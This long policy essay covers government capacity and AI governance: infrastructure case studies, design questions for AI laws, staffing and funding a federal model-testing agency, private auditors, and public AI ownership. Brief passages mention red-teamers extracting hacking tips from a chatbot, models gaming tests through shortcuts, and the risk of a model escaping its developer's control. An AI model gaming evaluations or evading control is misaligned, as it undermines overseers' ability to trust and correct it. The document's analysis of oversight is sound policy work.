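Healthcare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, opened on October 1, 2013. Six people enrolled on the first day. The Medicare agency had divided the work among dozens of contractors and kept responsibility for fitting the parts together, but it had too few people who knew how to do that. Contractors told Congress that tests of the complete system had begun only about two weeks before the launch. Political opposition had made the project larger, since most states declined to run their own insurance marketplaces, but neither lawsuits nor missing permits caused the website's failure.

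In late October, officials put one contractor in charge of the whole system and brought in experienced engineers from technology companies. By early December, the site worked for most users. The statute and the procurement rules did not change in that time. The rescue is unusually good evidence for Pahlka and Greenway's view that government needs skilled people with clear authority, but it does little to support the case against veto points.

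The rural broadband program looks much more like Bagley's account. Congress provided $42.5 billion in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. AEI's *Two Cheers for Abundance* (2026) lists conditions and preferences the Biden administration attached to the money on union labor, wages, minority-owned contractors, climate change and companies' data caps. By the end of 2024 the program had connected no homes. The Trump administration removed the conditions, and AEI cites an estimated saving of $21 billion, with construction to begin in 2026.

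But the conditions don't explain the whole delay. The old coverage maps showed service in places that had none, so Congress required new ones and a chance for companies and local governments to challenge them. Every state also needed an office able to run the grants. *An Abundance of Capacity* (Sandhu 2025) argues more generally that Washington cannot supply all the capacity that the abundance agenda needs. Some of the saving also comes from replacing fiber with cheaper satellite and wireless service, so the government is partly buying a different product. AEI notes that the Trump administration has threatened to attach its own conditions, about state AI regulation.

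Operation Warp Speed, the federal effort to develop a COVID-19 vaccine, began in May 2020, and the first vaccines were ready that December. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s, rather than the eight or nine Thompson gives. Seven months was still extraordinary, even though the vaccines drew on years of earlier research. The government backed several vaccine technologies at once because nobody knew which would work. It paid for clinical trials, ordered doses in advance, and contracted with the glassmaker Corning for vials that would survive extreme cold.

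Warp Speed saved time by doing steps in parallel, such as having companies manufacture doses before their trials had finished. If the trials had failed, the government would have paid for many useless doses. The trials still enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers, but officials removed some ordinary protections. They used flexible contracts outside normal procurement rules, and federal law shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits over the vaccines.

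In June 2023 a burning tanker truck brought down part of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Officials warned that repairs would take months. Governor Josh Shapiro declared an emergency, which let the state skip ordinary bidding and use a contractor that was already at work nearby. Crews worked around the clock to fill the gap with lightweight recycled glass and pave over it. The road reopened in 12 days, though the permanent bridge took many months longer.

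Both successes had a single goal that anyone could check, someone with the authority to set other goals aside, and freedom from the usual purchasing rules. They also had people on the government's side who knew the work. Warp Speed's chief adviser was a former head of vaccines at a major drug company, and Pennsylvania's transportation department regularly builds bridges. Money and deadlines don't explain the difference between these cases, since the broadband program had more money than it could spend and Healthcare.gov had a well-known deadline.

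Both projects were also emergencies, and few people stood to lose from either. Philadelphia already had the land and the route for its highway, and a vaccine factory doesn't divide a neighborhood. A new power line across 200 farms is a harder case, so its supporters can't assume that an emergency declaration would work as well.

Klein and Thompson naturally chose emergencies that went well. Britain also suspended normal competition in 2020 to buy protective equipment for its hospitals. It gave priority to suppliers recommended by politicians and officials, which the High Court later found unlawful, and spent billions of pounds on equipment the health service could not use. Relaxing procedure helped Pennsylvania because competent officials used the freedom well.

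### Objections from right and left

AEI, a center-right think tank, accepts half of the argument. It favors deadlines for permits, rules that expire unless Congress renews them, and liability for actual harm in place of precautionary regulation. But it opposes giving officials more capacity and discretion, because an interest group that captures a powerful agency can do more damage than one that captures a weak agency. Reason also worries that progressives want to deregulate mainly so that big government works better.

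Keeping staff small doesn't remove the risk of capture. The highway departments with too few engineers still spent public money, and they relied more on outside consultants for advice on how to spend it. AEI's own proposals also need capable officials. A permit deadline is useful only if somebody can finish the review in time, and a court can't assign liability for a technical failure unless somebody can explain what happened. AEI's objection is stronger against broad discretion, such as the power to favor one company over another, than against hiring people who understand the work.

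On the left, the anti-monopoly lawyer Sandeep Vaheesan calls the agenda failed neoliberal dogma in Project Syndicate's *Getting Abundance Right*. He groups its supporters with Elon Musk because both portray the state as an obstacle to prosperity, and he looks instead to the period when a bold federal government produced widely shared growth. Thompson also admires that period and describes Warp Speed as a New Deal-style program. The two sides disagree less about whether government should build than about whether environmental review and zoning prevent it from building. Vaheesan's criticism has some merit on housing, however, because looser zoning would mostly help private builders.

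Other critics say the argument overlooks corporate power. In *The Abundance Debate We're Not Having*, published in Combinations, the political scientist Henry Farrell notes that the book begins and ends with the question "Can we solve our problems with supply?" A company that dominates a market may prefer scarcity, because it can then charge more. If so, removing rules will not produce much new supply. The highway research gives this criticism some support. States pay less when more companies bid, and in most states the number of construction firms has fallen while the remaining firms have grown.

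Klein and Thompson's defenders can reply that procedure often protects powerful companies. Bagley notes that industry groups dominate the public comments on new regulations and have the lawyers to challenge the result. Limits on subcontracting, which reduce the number of firms able to bid, are also associated with higher road costs. But this reply applies only to power that depends on rules. A company that owns the only suitable site or most of the advanced chips will keep its advantage after permitting reform, and government would need competition law or public investment to address it.

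### Questions to ask of an AI law

The abundance argument applies differently to AI because a power line needs government approval before it can be built, while under present law an AI model can be released without it. Procedures that slow an agency therefore delay the power line but protect the AI developer from regulation. Under a licensing law, they would delay the model too. Such a law would be intended to block dangerous models, whereas most vetoes over power lines are side effects of laws about something else. A supporter of AI licensing can accept the abundance argument and ask for a single competent decision instead of many separate ones.

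Four questions help to show whether a proposed AI law could work:

- **Who must consent?** Count every office that can stop or delay a decision. The June 2026 executive order does well here, since the NSA director alone decides which models it covers. Frazier invents a future chip program in which five agencies must approve every project unanimously, and which spends only $50 billion of its $750 billion. The story is fiction, but if each agency approved 70 percent of projects independently, only 17 percent would pass.
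- **Who can sue, and what happens in the meantime?** Developers need a way to challenge an unfair order. But the 45-day emergency suspension in the July FRONTIER text would achieve little if a judge could routinely lift it in the first week. Copying Warp Speed's protection from lawsuits would be a mistake for AI, because liability is one of the few reasons a developer has to care about harm to outsiders.
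- **Who is hired?** A law that relies on private auditors still needs officials who can tell a good audit from a bad one. If nobody in the agency could do the test, the agency is in the position of a highway department that can't read its consultant's plans.
- **What happens when a deadline passes?** The law has to say whether the agency's silence then counts as approval or refusal. Suppose an office can review 20 models a year and receives 30. After two years, it has 20 models waiting, a full year of work. A deadline does not change that number, so the law also has to provide more reviewers or cover fewer models.

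## Building an agency that can test frontier models

Testing a frontier model takes weeks of work by people AI companies also want to hire. A model that fails a hacking test with one set of software tools may pass with a better set, so testers have to look for the setup that brings out its full abilities. They then read through long records of what the model did, because a flawed question can lower its score and the model can raise its score by taking a shortcut. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) describes this work in a May 2026 estimate of what CAISI would need. CAISI is now called CAISSI, but most documents about it predate the change.

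### What the testers need

Pay is the obvious difficulty. IFP's estimate assumes that each employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and costs about $350,000 with overhead. Anthropic was then advertising research engineering jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. At the extreme, Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, about 500 times the federal salary. CAISI can pay some senior staff more than the ordinary scale allows, but not nearly enough to match such offers.

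Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that a government tester can recruit good people anyway. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), which is no better than the American figure. Yet it lists more than 100 technical staff, and several of its leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The head of its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). His team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute also offers recruits influence, and its advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* promises "direct lines" to the prime minister's office.

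Testers also need the model early enough for the developer to fix the problems they find. In the United States they can get access only if the developer consents, and access has been uneven even within government. IFP reports that the cyberdefense agency CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

Experts disagree about how much computing power testing takes. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, considers it a minor cost, since testing means running a model rather than training one. But the British institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). IFP's fullest budget for CAISI implies about $6 million a year for computing, which could be too little if examiners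 have to let an agent work on a single hacking task for days.

Some tests, such as checking whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon, require classified information, so the examiners need security clearances and computers approved for secret material. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with high-security computing, at a cost of $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The facility must also contain the model, as incidents at the British institute show.

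### Money and independence

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and a loan from a federal technology fund adds about $5 million a year. At $350,000 per person, $15 million pays for about 43 people, with nothing left for computers. The British institute has £66 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this at almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times. ABC News' figure is higher mainly because it leaves out the loan.

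The European Commission announced in 2024 that it planned to employ more than 140 people in its AI Office. That figure included lawyers, economists and administrators, so the number who can test a model is much smaller. The office has legal powers that the other two lack, but Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that both the EU and the United States are struggling to fill critical AI posts. They blame Europe's difficulty on slow hiring and political pressure to balance the nationalities of the staff.

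CAISI may get more money. The president has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the $26 million that IFP thinks would pay for basic tests and standards. IFP estimates that everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI would cost $84 million. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, counts seventeen jobs in that plan, many of which are not testing. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. This comparison isn't much use, because a test doesn't cost more in a country with a bigger government.

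In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" but withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the $100 million, FedScoop reported.

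CAISI has had problems besides money. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet (2026), *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026), *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*). By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a Reuters report that cited The Information (Reuters (2026), *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). That would be a large loss for such a small office, though supporters of closer ties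 to the White House hope those ties will bring CAISI more prominence and money.

CAISI apparently tested Fable days before the government made Anthropic disable it in June. Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. The published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have reported flaws privately. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the best in Washington. Neither institute has the power to regulate, so the British institute's greater influence probably comes from money, stable leadership and access to ministers.

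### When the agency misses its deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on June 2, would make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models, but only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would test a model before its public release and recommend fixes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. CAISI could not block the release. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

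OpenAI wants to avoid a single gatekeeper and argues that releasing models in small steps is useful in itself. Fatima Faisal Khan, who reviewed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, criticized the exemption that applies when the agency is overloaded. The deadline also creates bad incentives, because a company that doesn't want its models tested benefits if CAISI's budget stays small or if several models arrive in the same week. It could also delay giving the examiners access. A law that sets such a deadline should at least start counting only when the examiners have everything they asked for.

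Under the opposite default, no model can be released until the agency finishes testing it. This keeps untested models off the market, but it also lets officials block a model by leaving its test unfinished, when a refusal would require them to give reasons that a judge could review. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Congress could grant that power and still set a deadline for testing, because blocking models that fail doesn't require the power to hold untested ones indefinitely.

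The default also affects who lobbies for the agency's budget. Because new drugs had to wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drug companies had a strong reason to want more reviewers. In 1992 they agreed to pay fees to fund more reviewers in return for review deadlines, and approvals became much faster. However, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed their data. If the finding is right, deadlines can lead to hurried approvals even at an agency with the power to refuse.

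Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. For example, the agency might have 30 days, plus one 30-day extension if it states in writing which tests remain. The developer could meanwhile serve a limited number of customers. The delay could never exceed 60 days, and Congress could see from the written reasons how often the agency was short of staff.

### How many examiners it takes

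None of these rules works well if the agency is always behind. Neither CAISI nor the British institute has published how many staff-weeks a full evaluation takes, so the following numbers are assumptions:

- Five developers each submit six models or major updates a year, making 30 evaluations.
- Each evaluation takes 60 staff-weeks, such as 15 people for four weeks.
- An examiner works 44 weeks a year and spends a quarter of that time building new tests, which leaves 33 weeks for evaluations.

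The yearly work is 30 × 60, or 1,800 staff-weeks. Dividing by 33 gives 55 examiners, and with any fewer the queue grows.

| Examiners | Evaluations a year | Models added to the queue each year | Yearly cost at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22 | 8 | $14 million |
| 55 | 30 | 0 | $19.3 million |
| 110 | 60 | 0 | $38.5 million |

An office of 55 can keep up only if models arrive at a steady rate, but developers often release models close together to compete with a rival. If all five submitted a model in the same month, testing them would take 300 staff-weeks, and 55 examiners would need two months to finish. Meeting a one-month deadline would take about 110 examiners, half of whom the agency would not need in an average month. The extra examiners could build tests in quiet periods, but a budget committee might see them as idle.

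With 40 examiners, eight of the 30 models would be released untested each year under OpenAI's default. Suppose again that one model in ten has a serious flaw that its developer missed, and that examiners find 70 percent of such flaws. Testing the skipped models would have caught about one such flaw every two years, or less often if the agency chose to skip those that looked safest. Under the opposite default, a model submitted at the end of the first year would wait more than four months for its test to begin, and one submitted at the end of the second year would wait almost nine months.

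Hiring fifteen more examiners would prevent both outcomes and cost $5.3 million a year. Under the assumptions used earlier, a month's delay to one major release might cost Anthropic $565 million, more than 100 times as much. Safety advocates and developers therefore both have a reason to want a larger agency, except for any developers that expect to benefit from the missed deadlines.

The number of examiners needed depends heavily on the assumptions. The agency would need 73 if longer agent tasks raised the work to 80 staff-weeks per evaluation, but only 28 if AI tools did half of the present work. IFP's $84 million budget includes $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running tests, which pays for about 39 people. On these assumptions, even that agency would fall behind, at least until it moved some of its many test builders to running tests, as IFP expects.

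### Capacity now and rules later

Winter and Bullock argue that government should avoid heavy regulation for now, while it hires experts, tests models, protects whistleblowers and collects information from developers. They call this strategy "radical optionality". They think there is a real possibility that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years, and that nobody can yet say which rules it will need. They also expect some government oversight of a technology with large military uses to be unavoidable, and think a competent regulator takes years to build.

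The case for waiting is that early rules often cover the wrong models. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new law.

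Requiring companies to report information is much easier. According to Winter and Bullock, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have made about five companies each send one email every few months. An agency that had read those emails for three years would write better rules than one that started gathering information after a disaster.

Winter and Bullock would spend "an almost unlimited amount" on this preparation, arguing that even a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost. But this argument would justify almost any program with some chance of helping. They also treat money as the limit, when the people who can do the work are scarce. A government that hired 300 of them at once might take some from the safety teams inside the labs, where they may be doing more good.

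The British institute has shown that an agency without legal powers can recruit and learn, but what it learns depends on what companies choose to show it. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers expect voluntary sharing to become less reliable as developers have more to lose by being open. They want CAISI and the White House science office to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case that happens.

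The timing is harder to defend. Winter and Bullock cite the fact that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023 as a reason not to displace state AI laws hastily. It is also a reason not to count on Congress to act quickly later. In 2022, Congress told the government to require reports of serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that four years later there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident. If Congress took a year to respond to an AI disaster and then added an 18-month wait like the one in the SAFE AI draft, the new rules would come two and a half years after the disaster.

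Bullock expects Congress to move in bursts after frightening events. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 led to bills, but by early December none had become law and CAISI had no large new budget. The United States has so far followed the strategy's advice to wait but neglected its advice to build.

Winter and Bullock's best answer is a conditional rule that Congress passes now but that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. For instance, testing could become compulsory once any model can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. A regulator would update the technical definition to keep the rule from becoming outdated, as SB 1047's threshold did. The libertarian worry about discretion applies here too, because an agency that can redefine the trigger can expand its own power. Congress could limit that power by letting the agency change how it measures the ability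 but not which ability triggers the rule.

### Paying private auditors instead

Private firms can offer higher salaries and hire faster than a federal agency. OpenAI's blueprint relies on them for yearly audits and for regular technical assessments by organizations that CAISI has certified. Khan argues for considering government testers instead, partly because five frontier developers are few enough for officials to check. The government uses certified private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private testers may make sense if the number of model versions and internal uses grows.

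The more serious problem is that the developer would choose and pay its auditor. The best evidence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

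An AI law could copy this approach directly, with developers paying into a common fund, the agency assigning the auditors, and its own examiners repeating some of the tests. Repeating the tests would be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could measure the same chimney again. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model might escape its developer's control, so an auditor could defend a lenient judgment as an honest one.

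Partnerships and gifts can create conflicts of interest, as fees can. In October CAISI's partnership with the data company Scale produced a test of models' risk in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. A well-designed test can be useful whoever owns its maker, but CAISI needs its own chemists to judge the design. IFP suggests a foundation through which industry and charities could support CAISI's work. This needs similar care, because a tester should not depend on gifts from the companies it tests.

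The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes another way around the hiring rules. An outside organization would run a federally funded research center for the Commerce Department under a long-term contract. The center would have much of a private firm's freedom over hiring, and its income wouldn't depend on pleasing developers, though it would still depend on Congress.

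Even if private organizations do the testing, someone in government has to supervise them. Winter and Bullock observe that the two best-known proposals for private AI regulation, by Dean Ball and by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, both rely on a capable public office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones. Private auditors can reduce the number of examiners the government needs, but it will still need some.

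### Signs that the testing is failing

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency that never finds serious flaws is a rubber stamp or is testing safe models. Under the earlier assumptions about hidden flaws, an agency that tests 30 models a year should find roughly two serious flaws a year. It would find none in about 11 percent of years, and none for two years running only about 1 percent of the time. A long clean record would then mean that developers had become much more careful or that the examiners were missing things. To find out which, the agency could have a separate team plant a flaw in a model and see whether the examiners find it. Outsiders can't use either check while CAISI's findings stay secret.

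Backlogs are easier to see if the agency publishes the dates on which it received each model and finished testing it. Average waiting times can mislead, because an agency can shorten them by running fewer or less thorough tests, so it should also publish the number of staff-weeks spent on each evaluation. If that number falls by half while models become more capable, the agency needs to show that better tools explain the change.

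Departures delay evaluations even when most posts are filled. Suppose a quarter of the examiners leave each year and it takes six months to hire and clear a replacement. One post in eight is vacant on average, so an office with 55 posts has 48 people and can finish 26 evaluations instead of 30. It would need 63 posts to keep 55 filled.

Khan thinks people will almost unavoidably move between the labs and the agency, because few others know how to test these models, and recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before an examiner can join a company. A long waiting period would deter some of the best applicants, who may want to spend only two years in government. A narrower rule would bar examiners from handling a company's models once they had started discussing a job there.

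## Paying for public AI or taking ownership of private developers

Testing and licensing can stop a company from releasing something dangerous, but they can't make the company work on a disease that few customers have. In a New York Times column of May 31, 2026, *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands*, Ezra Klein complained that AI policy has been almost entirely about preventing harm, and proposed ways for government to pay for benefits instead. Other newspapers ran the column as *There's something else we should be worrying about*.

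### Klein's agenda

The most ambitious idea in the column is a public option, a government model or service that competes with private ones. Klein suggests that "perhaps" there should be at least one frontier-level model under direct public control, but he names no budget or agency. Others use "public AI" more broadly. A Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper quoted by Lockwood uses the term to include publicly owned cloud computing and data, and regulating private AI like a utility.

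Klein wants government to buy computing power and make it affordable for universities and agencies, because Goldman Sachs can afford enormous amounts of it and public universities cannot. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a university team would pay about $550,000 to use 100 advanced chips for three months, which is more than many federal research grants provide in a year.

He also wants government to pay for new datasets. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of known protein structures that the National Science Foundation began funding in the 1970s. The bank's American operators have estimated that repeating the experiments behind it would cost around $20 billion. A company that paid for such a collection would have good reason to keep it secret. But scientists built the bank over decades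 because the structures were useful without AI, and nobody knew in 1975 that it would be used to train AlphaFold. A dataset with other uses is therefore a safer public investment than one whose only purpose is to train future AI.

Klein's other suggestions concern government services. An AI assistant could work through a person's tax return using data the Internal Revenue Service already holds, and later guide people to other benefits. This wouldn't require a public frontier model, because the government could rent a private one. Americans file about 160 million individual returns a year, so if each one used $1 of computing, the annual cost would be about $160 million.

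### How a purchase guarantee works

Much of the best AI will remain privately owned, so Klein would also give companies a reason to work on public problems. The government would define a result it wants, such as a drug, and promise to buy it if somebody produces it.

Suppose a disease affects 20,000 Americans. A company could use AI to look for a treatment, but development and trials would cost $100 million and have a 20 percent chance of success. The company expects to earn $10,000 per patient after manufacturing costs. The government then promises to buy enough for every patient if a treatment passes its trials, at a price that leaves the company $30,000 per patient after manufacturing costs.

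| | No guarantee | Guarantee | Guarantee, and AI doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Earnings if it succeeds | $200 million | $600 million | $600 million |
| Expected earnings | $40 million | $120 million | $240 million |
| After development costs | −$60 million | +$20 million | +$140 million |

With the guarantee, the company goes ahead with a project it would otherwise drop, and the government pays nothing in the four cases out of five where the treatment fails. The contract can also require fair distribution, which Klein wants.

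The price is hard to set because officials don't know the company's costs or its chance of success, and better AI makes their estimates outdated. The lowest price that works in this example leaves the company $25,000 per patient. If AI doubles the chance of success, $12,500 is enough, and a government that has already promised $30,000 overpays by $350 million. Companies could instead bid the smallest guarantee they would accept, though this works only if several are interested.

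In the best-known real guarantee, donors pledged $1.5 billion in 2009 for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major killer of children in poor countries. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder found in 2020 that the vaccine had reached more than 150 million children and had spread faster than a rotavirus vaccine that had no such guarantee. But the pneumococcal vaccine was nearly complete when the donors made their pledge, so the case is better evidence that guarantees lead companies to build factories than that they lead to new inventions.

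A guarantee also pays only at the end, so a start-up without $100 million can't use it unless investors trust the government to keep its word. Operation Warp Speed avoided this problem by paying for trials in advance. The buyer also needs a clear test of success. Drug trials provide one, and a battery contract could specify cost and hours of storage. If the government promised to buy "better schooling" from an AI company, it would probably get a product that raised scores on the test named in the contract, even if students didn't learn more.

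### The case against a government model

A week after the column appeared, Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), replied in the Washington Examiner. In *The government has no business in AI* (2026), he argued that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished", citing Healthcare.gov's failed launch and the billions of dollars the tax service needed to update its computers. He said the government would have to bid for scarce chips and engineers against the richest companies in history. He also expected legislators to fight to win the data center for their districts or keep it out, and to attach conditions about union labor or American-made equipment.

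Nighohossian also expects politicians to interfere with what the model tells people. Its designers would have to decide how much to trust the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times, and their decision might change with the president. This is a serious objection, but politicians can also influence privately owned models. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, which gives private developers a reason to adjust their models.

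The cost of a public frontier model depends on which expenses are included. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million in chips and energy, and that the cost of such runs had grown 2.4-fold a year. If that trend held, a leading run would cost about $1 billion at the end of 2026.

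The final training run is a small part of the expense. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that about a tenth of this went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments and unreleased models. If a public laboratory needed the same ratio, it would spend about $10 billion a year before paying its staff or serving users. That is more than the whole budget of the National Science Foundation, and over 600 times what CAISI has for testing models. It is also about 5 percent of the roughly $200 billion a year that Congress spends on research and development, so the country could afford it, though the model might need replacing within six months.

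Nighohossian is right that buying chips doesn't create more of them in the short run, so a chip that goes to a public laboratory is one a private company can't use. Klein wants this shift because he thinks companies chase corporate clients and neglect problems like rare diseases. The shift is worthwhile only if officials would choose better uses than customers do. They have a good case in basic research, where the benefits go mostly to people who never pay the researcher, but a poor one in office software.

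### What existing public programs have built

Switzerland has already produced a public model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing center and released it in September 2025, less than two years after starting the project. Anyone can download the model and inspect its training data and code. The developers trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, many of which commercial companies neglect.

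The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold for California's frontier law. At commercial prices, the chips would have cost about $15 million. Apertus performed about as well as open models of its size from the year before, but far worse than the best commercial models.

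CEI's prediction therefore holds for the frontier but not for public models in general. A government can build a useful model quickly if it has a good computer, a capable team and modest aims. Apertus is valuable to researchers who want to know exactly what data a model was trained on, and to speakers of Romansh. It puts little pressure on OpenAI's prices. Companies that give their models away already provide that pressure, and a government could adapt one of those models for much less than training its own would cost.

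The American program for researchers, the National AI Research Resource, has run as a pilot since January 2024. It has given hundreds of projects computing time, some of it on federal machines and some through equipment and cloud credits donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The donations stretch a small budget, but they leave academics who study AI companies dependent on some of those companies for computing. The federal task force that designed the program estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Its annual cost would be less than a twentieth of the public frontier laboratory's, and hundreds of teams could use it to pursue different ideas.

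The Genesis Mission is closer to a national AI effort. On November 24, 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to link its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform. Researchers would use it to train models for science and to run AI agents that test hypotheses. He gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show that the platform could work on one of them. The program avoids some of CEI's objections because the laboratories already exist and private companies supply many of the models and chips.

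A month before the order, the department had announced a machine with 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. At ordinary efficiency, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in under three weeks. The government could therefore have enough computing power to train a frontier-scale model fairly soon, if it stopped using the machine for other science. It would still lack the several hundred people who have learned to do this well through years of failed experiments.

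### Taking shares in the companies

A regulator can stop a company from releasing a model that helps people design viruses, but it normally can't make the company devote a tenth of its chips to tuberculosis research, replace its chief executive or share its profits with the public. Owners can do all of these things, and several politicians now want the public to be among the owners of AI companies.

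Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. The bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants* reports that the tax would cover firms with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones.

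Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 percent dividend would pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. But the companies may struggle to pay that dividend. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and companies that are still building data centers rarely pay large dividends. If the fund instead sold 5 percent of its shares each year to raise the money, after a decade it would own only about 30 percent of each company and have proportionally fewer votes.

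The office also says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses rather than the federal government. This is true in the sense that taxpayers would have put no money in, but the fund would lose half of whatever value disappeared, and people who had come to rely on its payments would notice the loss. The government would also be deciding on safety rules, and a rule that cut the companies' value by 1 percent would cost the fund $70 billion.

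One large advantage of common ownership is that it removes an owner's reason to support a race. In the earlier example of two companies, they earn 118 between them if both are careful, 90.5 if one cuts safety, and 95.2 if both do. Each company races because it hopes to win at the other's expense. An owner with half of both would gain nothing from that, so it would vote for caution at both companies. For the same reason, it would gain little from price competition between them, and customers might end up paying more.

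The levy could also discourage new competitors. Quartz (2026) reports that companies reaching the revenue threshold later would face the same transfer. Shareholders of a start-up worth $10 billion with $199 million in AI revenue would lose $5 billion if it grew slightly. French firms stayed below 50 employees to avoid much smaller costs, so this threshold would probably distort decisions much more. A levy that rose gradually with revenue would do less damage.

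Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, according to Fortune (2026), but a public stake also has supporters who disagree with him on most other issues. Trump has proposed that the government take equity in AI companies, though the White House hasn't said how much equity or what the government would do with it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favors a sovereign wealth fund, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares toward Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Sam Altman is also interested, according to the AP.

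A smaller stake can leave the government without control of the company. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The deal gives the public a share of any future profit but very little say over what Intel makes. Even so, a president whose government holds shares in one company has a motive to favor it over its rivals when awarding contracts or permits.

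### Nationalization and a single national project

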